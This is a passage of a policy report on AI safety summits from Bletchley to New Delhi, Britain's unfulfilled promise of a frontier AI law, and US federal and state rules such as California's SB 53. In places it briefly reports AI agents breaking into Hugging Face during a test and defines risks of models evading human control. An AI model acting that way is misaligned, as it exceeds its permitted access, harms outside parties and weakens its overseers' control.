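The French government also had a commercial interest in a more optimistic summit. It was trying to attract data centres, so it had little reason to spend two days on how AI might cause a catastrophe. On the eve of the meeting, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, most of it private. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU.

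Safety researchers were disappointed. Yoshua Bengio, who had just published the Safety Report, thought leaders had missed a chance to take the risks of frontier models seriously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and argued that governments needed to move faster to keep up with the technology. Campaigners had also called Bletchley a "missed opportunity", but for the opposite reason. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute thought the Paris summit's emphasis on benefits put the future of the Seoul commitments in doubt.

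### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The United States and the United Kingdom had both endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and both had changed governments since Seoul. They refused to sign the summit statement in Paris for different reasons.

The British government thought the statement was unclear about global governance and did not go far enough on AI's consequences for national security, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). The second complaint was fair, since the statement contains nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or national security. Days later, the government renamed its testing institute to emphasise security.

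Singh and colleagues infer the American reason from Vice-President J. D. Vance's speech at the summit. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) quotes his dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety".

The speech doesn't fully explain the refusal, because the Paris statement expresses very little worry about safety and proposes no regulation. It does contain several passages on international governance, including one in which participants reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel at the United Nations. The US government's later statements suggest that it disliked such passages more than anything in the text about safety.

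Britain officially wanted a more demanding text, while the United States wanted governments to move on from the subject. Neither government's refusal to sign gave the French much reason to put severe risks back in. Satisfying Britain would have meant adding material that Vance had just derided.

### The New Delhi Declaration

British officials had wanted about 100 people at Bletchley. Estimates of attendance in New Delhi, a year after Paris, range from 300,000 (Brookings) to about 600,000 (Singh and colleagues). S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, called this a deliberate effort to democratise the summit. India was the first host from the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

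The declaration has seven themes, which the Indian government called "chakras". Each comes with at least one voluntary project, according to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

| Theme | Main project |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on access to the basic resources needed to build and use AI |
| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy |
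| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience of wider AI use |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles and a guide for energy-efficient AI |

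The Impact Commons illustrates India's aims. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms, and lists the money, staff and technology it needs so that officials elsewhere can judge whether it would work for them. African courts, which share the common law tradition, are already trying it. Singh and colleagues suggest that the collection should also include failed projects.

Governments promised very little in the declaration, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times. For six of the seven themes, they only "take note" of a project, a phrase that in UN practice means neither approval nor disapproval. The declaration also takes note of a charter on access to AI resources, which 25 countries and organisations have endorsed, fewer than a third as many as endorsed the declaration itself.

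The theme closest to Bletchley's concerns is "secure and trusted AI". Under it, governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and wrote that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects", but did not say what might go wrong. The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration. According to Singh and colleagues, the summit's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" had proposed an AI Safety Commons. This seems to appear in the declaration as the Trusted AI Commons.

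Published counts of the endorsers differ mainly because countries kept joining, and partly because some counts include organisations. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that on 21 February 2026 the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the total as 86 countries and two international organisations, which together make the 88 in most early reports. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then raised the total to 91, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Some later accounts count the two organisations twice, giving "92 countries" and then adding the organisations.

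### The money

Fortune reported that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in Indian AI and advanced technology within two years. The conglomerate Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years, and the Adani Group promised $100 billion by 2035. These two pledges, the largest, total $210 billion, but most of the money may arrive after the minister's two-year period.

The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, notes that Microsoft's $50 billion for the Global South and Google's $15 billion data centre project were existing plans, re-announced. Even so, the summit worked as an investment fair. OpenAI became the first customer of a new Indian data centre business, and Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru.

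The Indian government's Economic Survey had warned that rapid growth in data centres could put "severe stress" on the electricity grid and groundwater. The declaration's principles on energy efficiency place no obligation on the companies building data centres.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

On 19 February, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen companies and organisations joined, according to Singh and colleagues. The Asia Group names eleven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Amodei, who had criticised the Paris summit, was among the executives who appeared on stage with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi.

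There are two commitments, though Vaishnaw's speech gave the impression of four because he numbered three versions of the same commitment separately, as the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) shows. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) gives the titles of the two commitments.

Under "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", the companies promise to publish statistics on how people use their systems. They must first remove personal details and combine the data from many users. Governments could use the results to see, for instance, which occupations rely on AI most and which skills workers will need. According to *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026), the companies may publish the statistics themselves or through international collaborations. The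 statistics are due by the next summit, in Geneva.

"Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations" is a promise to improve tests of how well AI works in different languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests cover poorly. Companies will work with governments and local experts on datasets and benchmarks, but can choose their own tools and methods.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed this promise as a "massive step forward". They explained why translating an English test is not enough. Tuberculosis, for example, is much more common in India than in most Western countries, so a translated health test might leave out questions that Indian patients ask. They also warned that the commitment could become a box-checking exercise unless companies publish detailed results and independent evaluators test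 the models too.

In Seoul, companies had promised to set limits on risk and, in extreme cases, to withhold a model that exceeded them, as the text in AGORA shows. The New Delhi commitments are easier to keep because they only require companies to collect and publish information, and companies would not have to delay a release because of what they found. They are also somewhat easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has published its usage figures but can't easily tell whether it judged its safeguards honestly.

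The promise on languages could still help with safety, because the government testing institutes had found that safeguards work better in some languages than in others. But as described, the commitment does not require companies to test safeguards, and its emphasis is on making AI useful to more people.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Fortune that child safety, national security and loss of control had been "discussed in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" but had not reached the official outcome. Computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments, and hoped these commitments would lead to binding international agreements.

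Nothing agreed in New Delhi was binding, as Amnesty International and other groups objected, but governments had not bound themselves or the companies at Bletchley or in Seoul either. The greater loss was that the New Delhi texts contained no voluntary promise to set risk thresholds. Legislatures can turn such a promise into law, as some have tried to do.

### American endorsement and Chinese absence

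The United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration after refusing to sign the Paris statement. Britain's endorsement is hard to reconcile with its earlier objection that the Paris statement did too little on national security and global governance, because the New Delhi text did no more on national security and dropped global governance altogether.

The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, even though Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit that it would "totally reject global governance of AI". The declaration's wording helps explain the decision. Unlike the Paris statement, it does not contain the word "governance", and in it governments promised to respect "national sovereignty". Brookings reads the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing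 binding international rules. It may also show that an administration hostile to global rules will sign only a text that requires very little of it.

Washington also had commercial and strategic reasons to make India's summit a success. Kratsios offered other countries "sovereign" AI built on American chips, cloud services and models, and told them that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to reduce dependence on China in the supply chains for chips and critical minerals. India and the United States also pledged to favour growth over restriction in their AI regulation.

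China endorsed the declaration but was barely represented at the meeting, which fell in the week of the Lunar New Year. None of the eleven companies that The Asia Group names in the New Delhi commitments is Chinese, whereas China's Zhipu.ai had signed in Seoul. China's limited involvement mattered little for a text about adoption, but it would matter a great deal for any agreement on dangerous models, since the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Fortune.

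### The four summits compared

Singh and colleagues count 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi text. They seem to have counted "safe" as well as "safety", since the Paris statement contains the word "safety" only four times, once as part of the name of the Bletchley summit.

Word counts show how the agenda shifted, but governments can repeat a word without committing to anything. Comparing the dangers they named and the demands they made is more useful. Seoul has two rows here because leaders and ministers adopted separate texts, both of which the Australian Department of Industry reproduces.

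| Text | Is catastrophic harm named? | Is loss of control named? | Are thresholds mentioned? | What are developers asked to do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes, "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes, as "issues of control" | No | Test their systems for safety and be open about plans to reduce dangerous capabilities |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | No | No | No | Nothing specific; leaders note the companies' own commitments |
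| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | "Severe risks", including help with chemical or biological weapons | Yes, as evading human oversight | Yes, with proposals planned before Paris | Assess, prevent and remedy harm, and work with governments on safeguards |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | No | No | Nothing specific; governments note the earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | No | No | No | Nothing specific; governments recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" |

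The change was more gradual than the summits' names suggest. Leaders in Seoul had already put innovation and inclusivity beside safety and left the severe risks to their ministers. The sharpest break came between the ministers' statement of May 2024 and the Paris statement of February 2025, which had none of the earlier detailed language on weapons, deception and thresholds. The main further change in New Delhi was the loss of the safety and governance vocabulary that had remained in Paris.

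### Retreat or correction?

Governments paid less attention to severe risk as the evidence for it grew, which supports those who see a retreat. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks of frontier AI, and planned to sustain that understanding "as capabilities continue to increase". Capabilities did increase, and by the time governments met in New Delhi, the latest Safety Report had found that several developers could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

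Anthropic cited governments' turn towards competitiveness and growth when it loosened its safety policy in the same month as the New Delhi summit. Self-assessment depends partly on companies expecting governments to ask about the results one day, and the Paris and New Delhi summits had given them little reason to expect this.

The other reading is that Bletchley was too narrow and the later hosts corrected it. Singh and colleagues argue that the early summits dealt mainly with the concerns of countries and companies that build frontier models. Most countries don't build them, and need to know whether AI will work in their languages, whether they can afford the computing power, and whether a foreign supplier can cut them off. Brookings also attributes the new agenda to a desire across much of the world to share in AI and a fear of being excluded.

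In New Delhi, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, argued that every government and hospital using AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". His concern was reasonable. Four months later, the American order to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 showed how quickly a government could take a model away from its users.

The growth in the number of endorsers is weaker evidence for this reading. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi text, compared with 28 at Bletchley, but British officials had deliberately kept their summit small, and a less demanding text is easier to endorse. The shift also began in Paris rather than in the Global South. India co-chaired that summit, but the host, France, is a rich country with its own frontier developer.

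Developing countries had not objected to work on severe risks either. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and their ministers joined the Seoul statement on biological weapons, human oversight and thresholds. During the New Delhi summit, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a network for AI safety research suited to developing countries. A country that builds no frontier models could still suffer a cyberattack or pandemic made possible by a foreign model, and it has even less say over that model than the country where the developer is based.

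Developing countries' demands therefore explain why hosts added access, languages and jobs to the agenda, but not why they had to drop severe risks. The Seoul ministers' statement has separate sections on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and covers both thresholds for dangerous models and support for small businesses and developing countries. Governments could have kept the safety section in Paris and New Delhi while expanding the other two. Widening the agenda corrected an earlier gap, but governments retreated by dropping the work on thresholds. Those that build or host frontier developers bear more of the responsibility for that retreat than other governments do.

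## The United Kingdom: a promised law that was not introduced

Britain hosted the first summit, set up one of the first government testing institutes and helped secure the companies' commitments in Seoul. The Labour Party, which has governed since July 2024, promised a law on the most powerful AI models but had not introduced one by early December 2026.

### Sunak's case for waiting

A week before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate AI. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood. His government's white paper of March 2023 had left AI to existing regulators, each of which was to apply five general principles in its own field. The principles, which included safety and fairness, had no statutory force.

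This works best when an AI system has one purpose. A medical regulator can examine a tool for reading X-rays, but a general-purpose model belongs to no sector until somebody uses it for a particular task. Sunak relied on the companies' promises of early access to cover that gap. In February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, but only once the risks were better understood.

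Parliament gave the government conflicting advice. A House of Lords committee argued that a narrow focus on safety could leave Britain behind. Tech Monitor reported that this surprised industry observers who thought the government's approach was already hands-off. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee endorsed regulation by sector, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. But the committee also found that the testing institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release, and it asked the next government to name any company that had refused access, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

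### Labour's narrow bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, followed on 17 July. The government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those companies, and listed no AI bill for the session.

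Ministers planned a short bill. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that it would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. Companies would have had to give the government their most advanced models for testing.

The bill would have required companies to submit their models for outside testing, which had been voluntary. It could also have settled how much access companies had to give, which they and officials had disputed since 2023. But the testing requirement would not in itself have obliged companies to act on the results. Ministers did not explain what would happen if the institute found a serious danger and the developer disagreed.

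Some critics thought the planned bill was too narrow. In evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, one witness complained that the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected it to do little about the effects of systems already in use, such as ChatGPT. The witness described the bill's limits fairly, but its narrow scope should also have made it easier to pass, because it would have affected only a few companies.

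### Two reasons for delay

Ministers postponed the bill in early 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to the White House. They wanted to stay aligned with Washington and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In January, Kyle had introduced a plan to use AI for economic growth. In February, with its own bill on hold, the government refused to sign the Paris statement and asked other countries for firmer language on national security.

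By June, Kyle had a different reason for the delay, which was that he wanted a wider bill that would also cover copyright, including whether AI companies may train models on books and music without permission. Baroness Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, had led peers that spring in repeated attempts to make AI companies disclose the works they used. The wider bill could not be ready before the next King's Speech.

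Combining safety testing with copyright made the safety measure harder to pass. Testing a few frontier models affected a handful of developers, while the whole technology industry was in dispute with publishers, musicians and film-makers over copyright. Under the new plan, a rule on dangerous models would have to wait until the government settled that dispute.

Some people in the party lost patience. In December, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) called on Labour to keep its promise. It also went well beyond the original plan and proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with the testing institute as the regulator. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, took almost the opposite view in April 2026. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he was asked about requiring independent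 safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities, and answered that the "vast majority" of AI should be regulated at the point of use. He said the institute's role was to build evidence to inform the government.

The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. In a Lords debate on 4 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer attributed the government's hesitation to a fear of impeding growth and said ministers pointed to Europe as a warning. The peer also noted that the government was passing cybersecurity legislation covering many sectors but had held back from anything comparable on AI safety. Four months later, ministers used that cybersecurity legislation to deal with AI.

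### The break-ins put legislation back on the agenda

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan, by then a minister attending Cabinet. In her letter of 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what rules required companies to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

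Onwurah also argued that Matt Clifford had a clear conflict of interest. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. The case illustrates how few people Britain relies on for expertise in both government and industry, though Onwurah's letter does not show that lobbying delayed the bill.

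Ten days later another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which identified gaps in existing protections and uncertainty over legal liability. Breese wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that by October the government, now led by Andy Burnham, was presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

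Narayan (2026) set out the government's position in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October. He wrote that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. He promised plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and research into ways of verifying companies' claims about their systems. He also extended a programme in which government departments use AI to find weaknesses in their own software. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 weaknesses across 18 departments.

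Most of these measures prepare Britain to withstand an incident rather than require developers to prevent one. The exception was a proposal to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords.

### What the cyber bill amendment would do

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy, water and health care, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. It extends those duties to more of the companies these services depend on. It was not designed for frontier AI. In August, Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one definition, to find out whether the bill covered large language models and chatbots. Her proposal is in the bill's amendment list.

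The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim was to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Industry consultation and secondary legislation would follow. Secondary legislation means detailed rules that ministers make under an existing act, which Parliament can usually accept or reject but not change.

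Critics thought the new clause went much further. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. Officials could inspect companies, test their systems and order them to test their own models, and ministers could impose sanctions on those that refused.

An example helps to reconcile the two accounts. Suppose a British energy company runs part of its operations on an American model. The company falls under the bill because it provides an essential service. Smith explains that the bill could then also cover the model and its developer, as a critical supplier. The developer would be covered because the service depends on its model, wherever the developer has its headquarters.

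The critics are therefore right about the geographical reach, and the government is right that the powers are tied to essential services. But the powers go beyond incidents, because officials could inspect a company or order tests before anything had gone wrong. Narayan's aims were also partly preventive, since they included reporting near misses and reducing AI-driven risk across organisations.

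The clause is still a poor substitute for the bill Labour promised. It would apply to a developer when an essential service uses its model, whereas Labour had planned tests of the most powerful models before release. Rules for the security of computer systems can address cyberattacks and some forms of loss of control, but they are badly suited to a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The clause could eventually cover all the leading developers, because so many organisations use their models, but the number affected depends on the secondary legislation.

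Smith also objected that the government had added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which probably left one day for proper scrutiny. The complaint is reasonable for a power whose details ministers would settle later. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the bill was still before Parliament at the end of the month.

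### "Guardrails for growth"

On 13 October, the day after Narayan's statement, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began hearings on AI safety. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns, and MPs questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their evidence. The testing institute and senior officials appeared last. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) quotes its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, as saying that companies could not have the "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

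The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its findings, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members belong to the governing party, but the committee was blunt about the government's record. It said that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It praised the testing institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a developer disagree about a model's safety.

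The committee identified ten gaps. The right-hand column below adds a case or consequence for each.

| What Britain lacks | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and limits on risk | Companies set their own thresholds, which outsiders can hardly compare |
| A legal right of access to models | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first letting the institute test it |
| Independent verification of safety claims | The public mostly has to trust companies' accounts of their own safeguards |
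| Controls on training, internal use and containment | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test |
| Safety evidence before release | Google published details of its tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro a month after release |
| Mandatory reporting of incidents | The government may learn of a failure only when a company chooses to disclose it |
| A power to restrict or halt deployment | The institute can warn about a model but cannot keep it off the market |
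| Stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them |
| Adequate liability and redress | People harmed by AI may be unable to establish who is responsible |
| Enough protection for whistleblowers | Employees may be the only people outside management who know about a danger |

Labour's narrow bill would have dealt with the second gap and perhaps part of the third. The cyber bill amendment could help with access, containment and incident reporting where essential services are involved. Neither would settle how much risk is acceptable. The committee thought a government accountable to Parliament should decide that.

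The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made recommendations on each gap and proposed five approaches, all of which it thought might be needed. The most ambitious is a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a general duty could cover dangers that nobody had listed when the law was written, though courts or a regulator would have to decide how much prevention was enough. The other four are targeted rules for known risks, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

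Its title reflects an economic argument. The committee used OECD estimates to calculate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and argued that people would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it. But the figure does not show how much of that gain depends on regulation. The summer's incidents are a stronger argument for the committee's proposals.

### Would a law cost Britain access to the best models?

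The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law in a BBC interview on 6 December. He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty (Constantin, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, 2026). He worried that Britain might legislate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Making the risks go away was "not as easy" as passing a law, he said (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). The concentration of development in the United States and China was central to his case (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

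Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The two men were partly talking about different things. Byrne's own committee had said that most leading developers were outside Britain's jurisdiction, and Parliament cannot control how a company in California or Beijing trains a model. But it can decide what a company must do before selling a product to British customers. Foreign carmakers and drug companies already have to meet British rules, and the Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to foreign websites with users in Britain.

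The government's own amendment also weakens Reynolds's argument. It lets officials inspect foreign developers whose models support British essential services, which presupposes that British law can reach those developers. The claim that Britain has no one to regulate is not quite true either, because Google DeepMind is based there.

Reynolds's warning that companies might respond by withholding their models is better supported. The research centre GovAI found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith cites these figures as a warning against regulation, but they can also be read as reassurance, because the EU has far more AI regulation than Britain and the difference is only four percentage points. Britain had delays without any frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial decisions must have caused them.

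The comparison with the EU has limits. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable only in August 2026, so companies may not yet have shown how they will respond. The EU is also a much larger market than Britain, and a company willing to meet European requirements might decide that the British market did not justify a separate test. That risk would be smaller if Britain asked for safety documents that developers already prepare for other governments, and greater if it demanded the models' weights or claimed a power to block releases.

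Officials also fear that the testing institute might lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. That access is valuable, since the institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours. But Anthropic's refusals and the White House's request for first review had shown in September that the access was insecure even without a law.

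The US government later dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Narayan said weeks of work with the companies and the US government had preserved the institute's access, and confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Supporters of the voluntary approach can call this a diplomatic success, though it left Britain's access dependent on the US government.

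A statute might have made September's dispute worse. If British law had required Anthropic to submit a model while the White House was asking it not to, the company would have had to defy one of the two governments, and it might have delayed the model's British release to avoid choosing. This is the best argument for Reynolds's caution, because a legal right of access is much less useful if the American government opposes it. But the argument applies mainly to compulsory testing of unreleased models. It is weaker against incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which need not require a company to give Britain a model that the American government wants withheld.

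Byrne's answer also has a weakness, because conditions of sale would not apply to a model that a developer uses or tests only internally, as in the Hugging Face break-in. They would also do little about open-weight models, which people in Britain can download from abroad. Britain needs to work with other countries on those dangers, as both sides accept. The committee wants a global convention during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, while the government is pursuing international limits through the Manchester Compact.

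Reynolds was also resisting pressure from within the state. Days earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. The government can agree with her without changing its position, because companies can follow a norm voluntarily.

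## The United States: a revoked order, state laws and unpassed federal bills

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Joe Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to make developers of very large AI models report to the federal government. An executive order instructs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. No publicly known general-purpose model had passed 10²⁶ at the time. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, but they didn't need anyone's approval to continue.

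Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from companies to judge whether industry can meet the needs of national defence. Using it let the government act quickly, but the power to collect information did not let it set safety standards, and critics argued that Congress had never meant the law for routine oversight of software. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order that day.

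### Voluntary tests and an unpublished framework

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan mainly aimed to speed up AI development, but it also warned that the most powerful models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and nuclear weapons. It told the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate models for these dangers in partnership with developers, so testing remained voluntary.

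Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and showed what it could do in cyberattacks. Bullock writes that the White House had until then spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. In early June, Trump signed an order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Because the White House has kept its testing framework secret, outsiders don't know which models it covers or what happens when a model does badly in the tests.

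In the same month as the order on voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend Fable 5. Under Biden, developers knew in advance which models they had to report, and the government claimed no power to stop those models. By the summer of 2026, developers had no federal duty to report, but officials could order them to withdraw a product, which is a stronger and much less predictable form of control.

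### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Meanwhile, states had begun to legislate. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models even when they weren't used in risky settings. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53.

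New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after they agreed to amend it. The amendments of March 2026 removed the ban and brought most of the text into line with California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found this pattern across the states it studied, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

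| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | The same |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates | The same |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
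| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Where reports go | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The attorney general enforces the law in each state.

Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Faulty hospital software that harmed 60 patients through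 bad dosage advice would not count.

California requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risk, uses outside assessors, secures its model weights and deals with incidents. It must also cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally. The developer must publish a report, including a summary of its risk assessment, by the day it releases a new model. The state also protects employees who report dangers.

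These duties would have changed some of the cases in which the voluntary system fell short. SB 53 would not have allowed Google to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. The law also requires a covered developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change to its framework. xAI did not clearly do this when it dropped specific limits. Mistral and Z.ai, which still have no framework, would need one only if they passed both the computing and the revenue thresholds.

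### A legal duty to follow the company's own rules

Neither state sets the thresholds. One developer could promise to withhold any model that helps a novice make a pathogen, while a competitor promises to withhold only a model that can make one without human help. Both would comply if they published their limits and kept to them, although the competitor would have accepted far more risk. Either could also weaken its framework later if it explained why, as the Seoul commitments already allowed. SB 53, then a month old, therefore did not prevent Anthropic from rewriting its promise to pause.

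The laws give companies some reason to be vague, because a company that makes a precise promise can be fined for breaking it. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded companies after Seoul, had accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework appeared to require. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and admitted that its wording was ambiguous.

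The laws are still worth having because a court can now decide whether a company followed its framework, and California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the maximum fine is small. In California, a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the fullest duties, would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue for a violation.

California may go further. On 18 November 2026 its government recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. If legislators adopt the recommendations, officials would make some of the decisions that companies now make themselves. Illinois legislators also passed SB 315, a bill on frontier models, in May.

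### The attempts to override state laws

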